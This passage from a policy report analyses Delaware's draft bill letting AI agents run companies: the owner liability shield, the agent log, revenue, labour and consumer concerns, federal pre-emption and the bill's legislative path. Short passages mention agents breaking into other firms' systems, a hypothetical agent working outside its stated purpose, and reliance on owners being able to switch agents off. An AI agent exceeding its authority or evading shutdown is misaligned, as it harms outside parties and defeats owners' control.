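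The best reply to Baker is that the owner of a Delaware LLC already has similar protection without putting in any money. If legislators denied that protection to AICs, firms would keep running their agents through LLCs, and victims would get neither the reserve nor the log. But this reply holds only if firms can keep using LLCs on the present terms. Legislators could instead require any company that lets an agent run its business to hold a reserve, whatever its legal form.

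The Next Web called the shield "a gift" to AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The draft gives the shield to the owner, which makes the complaint more serious. An AI system has no savings to protect, but an owner will worry less about letting an unpredictable agent run a business if somebody else bears most of the loss. Delaware would answer that the committee can refuse a dangerous application or require insurance before approving it, but both safeguards depend on the committee spotting the danger beforehand.

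Jenkins, writing for corporate lawyers, thought people might one day see the proposal as the moment when the AI craze "jumped the shark". He also reported Ann Lipton's doubt about whether the shield would work, which runs counter to Baker's complaint. If the shield is weak, owners have more to fear from the AIC than victims do, and few firms will apply.

### Could the log defeat the shield?

The Innovation Attorney, whose author has drafted Delaware company agreements for three decades, is more hopeful about the AIC. Disputes over who had authority to sign a contract usually depend on an email chain or an improperly filed resolution. An agent that records its own limits and actions could be "the biggest improvement agency law has seen in a generation", or, if the system fails, a new single point of failure.

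The newsletter also discusses whether the log could be used as evidence to defeat the shield. In some cases it could. Suppose Brandywine Direct's agent starts advising hotels on kitchen ventilation, which has nothing to do with coffee, and one of them has a fire. The log contains 40 such conversations over four months, and Brandywine was entitled to read all of them. A lawyer would argue that Brandywine should have known the agent was working outside the statement of purpose, and might win.

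The log benefits the public because the exceptions to the shield are of little use if nobody can prove they apply. It could also help a careful owner by showing that she noticed the first conversation and stopped the agent. But a careless owner would have a reason to record as little as the draft's loose wording allows.

### Revenue

The Innovation Attorney's last question is whether the roughly $2 billion that Delaware earns from companies each year will push legislators to make the AIC permanent before the courts have tested it. The temptation would come from what a permanent form might earn if founders across the country adopted it, since twenty AICs in the test would pay a total of only $20,000 in annual tax.

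Supporters can reply that the same income gives Delaware a reason to be careful. Companies pay to register there largely because they trust its law, so a scandal over one AIC could cost the state more than thousands of AICs would bring in. But Patibanda-Sanchez, who hopes for that revenue, would also set the minimum capital amount. Giving that decision to someone else, such as the state's insurance commissioner, would be a simple way to keep it separate from the goal of raising revenue.

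### Workers, consumers and safety

Most of the public argument has come from company lawyers, technology sites and politicians. Unions, national consumer groups and AI safety organizations do not appear to have taken prominent positions on the draft, although each would have reason to object.

A union would notice that the draft has no rules about employees. An AIC could hire and dismiss people through its agent, and owe them wages that its owner would not have to pay personally. If the company becomes insolvent, the draft ranks only the state's annual tax ahead of other debts. The sum is small, but workers might ask why the state should come first. Supporters could fairly answer that an ordinary LLC's owner doesn't guarantee wages either, and that state employment law would still apply unless the relevant agency agreed to waive it.

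Consumer groups could point out that customers would have to take even small disputes to the Court of Chancery. The draft currently seems to exclude individuals from the test, which protects them from having to bring such disputes there but would leave legislators with no evidence on how AICs treat the public.

Safety researchers would probably care more about control than about compensation. TechSpot cited recent incidents in which agents had broken into other companies' systems as a reason not to put one in charge of a business. A company form gives an agent a bank account and the authority to sign contracts, though no new technical skill. LoPucki thought the account and authority would make rogue software much more dangerous. The reply is that an AIC always has an owner who has sworn that they can switch the agent off, though how reassuring this is depends on whether anyone checks that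 claim.

### AI money in the attorney general's race

Delaware's attorney general would have a vote on the Sandbox Committee, could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, and would enforce consumer-protection law against it.

The office of attorney general was on the ballot in 2026. Karl Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, published by Spotlight Delaware on 4 September, that a new political group with links to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary. The spending raised tensions in the contest.

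AI companies have many other reasons to care who holds the office, so the advertising is not evidence of support for the AIC. In October the incumbent, Kathy Jennings, joined other attorneys general in the bankruptcy case of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. According to the State of Delaware's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), their filing raised serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and asked for protections for children. An attorney general who took the same approach to AICs could be the most demanding member of the committee, but could block an application only if at least four other members also withheld their votes.

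The state legislature has also considered making AI companies more liable. CCIA, a technology trade association, opposed a Delaware chatbot bill, HB 306, partly because of its strict liability provisions. A legislator who supported that bill might find it hard to vote to shield the owners of AI-run companies from liability.

### Could Washington override the state?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but courts can block such a law. *AI Liability Framework* reports that a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement of Colorado's AI law on 27 April 2026, about two months before it was due to take effect.

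These efforts are aimed at states that restrict AI, and Delaware's bill would mostly relax restrictions, so the administration has little reason to attack it. A broad federal law could still damage the bill by accident. If Congress barred states from regulating AI but left company law alone, the duty to keep a log might be struck down while the owner's protection stayed in force. A clause in the draft's Chapter 81 makes this more likely, because it keeps the rest of the chapter in force if a court strikes down one part.

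Congress has been slow to act on AI. Representatives Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to review federal and state AI rules, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House went home early in September without passing the AI measures many people had called for, and stayed away until after the midterm elections.

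Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democratic draft that would help injured people sue AI developers for damages. The draft would not conflict with Delaware's shield, which protects owners but not developers. It could make the AIC more acceptable, because a victim who couldn't collect from the owner would have a better chance of collecting from the company that built the agent.

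### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026 the bill was still a draft. Quinn found on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. On 1 December Clark (2026) still treated it as a proposal in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies*, a column on the conservative site RedState, and asked who would be liable if things went wrong. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, had told Spotlight Delaware in June that legislators would not consider the bill until 2027.

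The new General Assembly convenes on 12 January 2027. The bill would need a sponsor, and it would need a new heading because the draft names the outgoing legislature. It would then go through committee hearings, where the public could comment, and floor votes in both houses before reaching Governor Meyer.

The bill needs a three-fifths majority because it would charge every AIC a tax of $1,000 a year. Delaware's constitution requires that majority for any new tax or licence fee, according to the summary at the end of the draft. Seventeen of the 41 representatives, or nine of the 21 senators, could therefore stop the bill by voting no or staying away. Sponsors could probably avoid the requirement by removing the tax and the application fee, but other taxpayers would then have to pay for the programme. Extending the act after three years would probably need three-fifths again, because it would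 extend the tax.

Party lines are hard to predict. The bill's loudest opponent in Washington is a Republican, but Jeff Spiegelman, the Republican whip in Delaware's House, backed the sandbox in a 2025 Delaware News announcement. He did so before anyone had published a plan for a liability shield.

Some version of the test has a good chance of passing, because the governor wants it and no organized campaign has formed against it. The shield is more likely to change, because Comer and Andrew Baker attacked it and legislators could narrow it without giving up the test. Legislators don't have to decide quickly, since a bill that hasn't passed when the session ends on 30 June 2027 carries over to the 2028 session.
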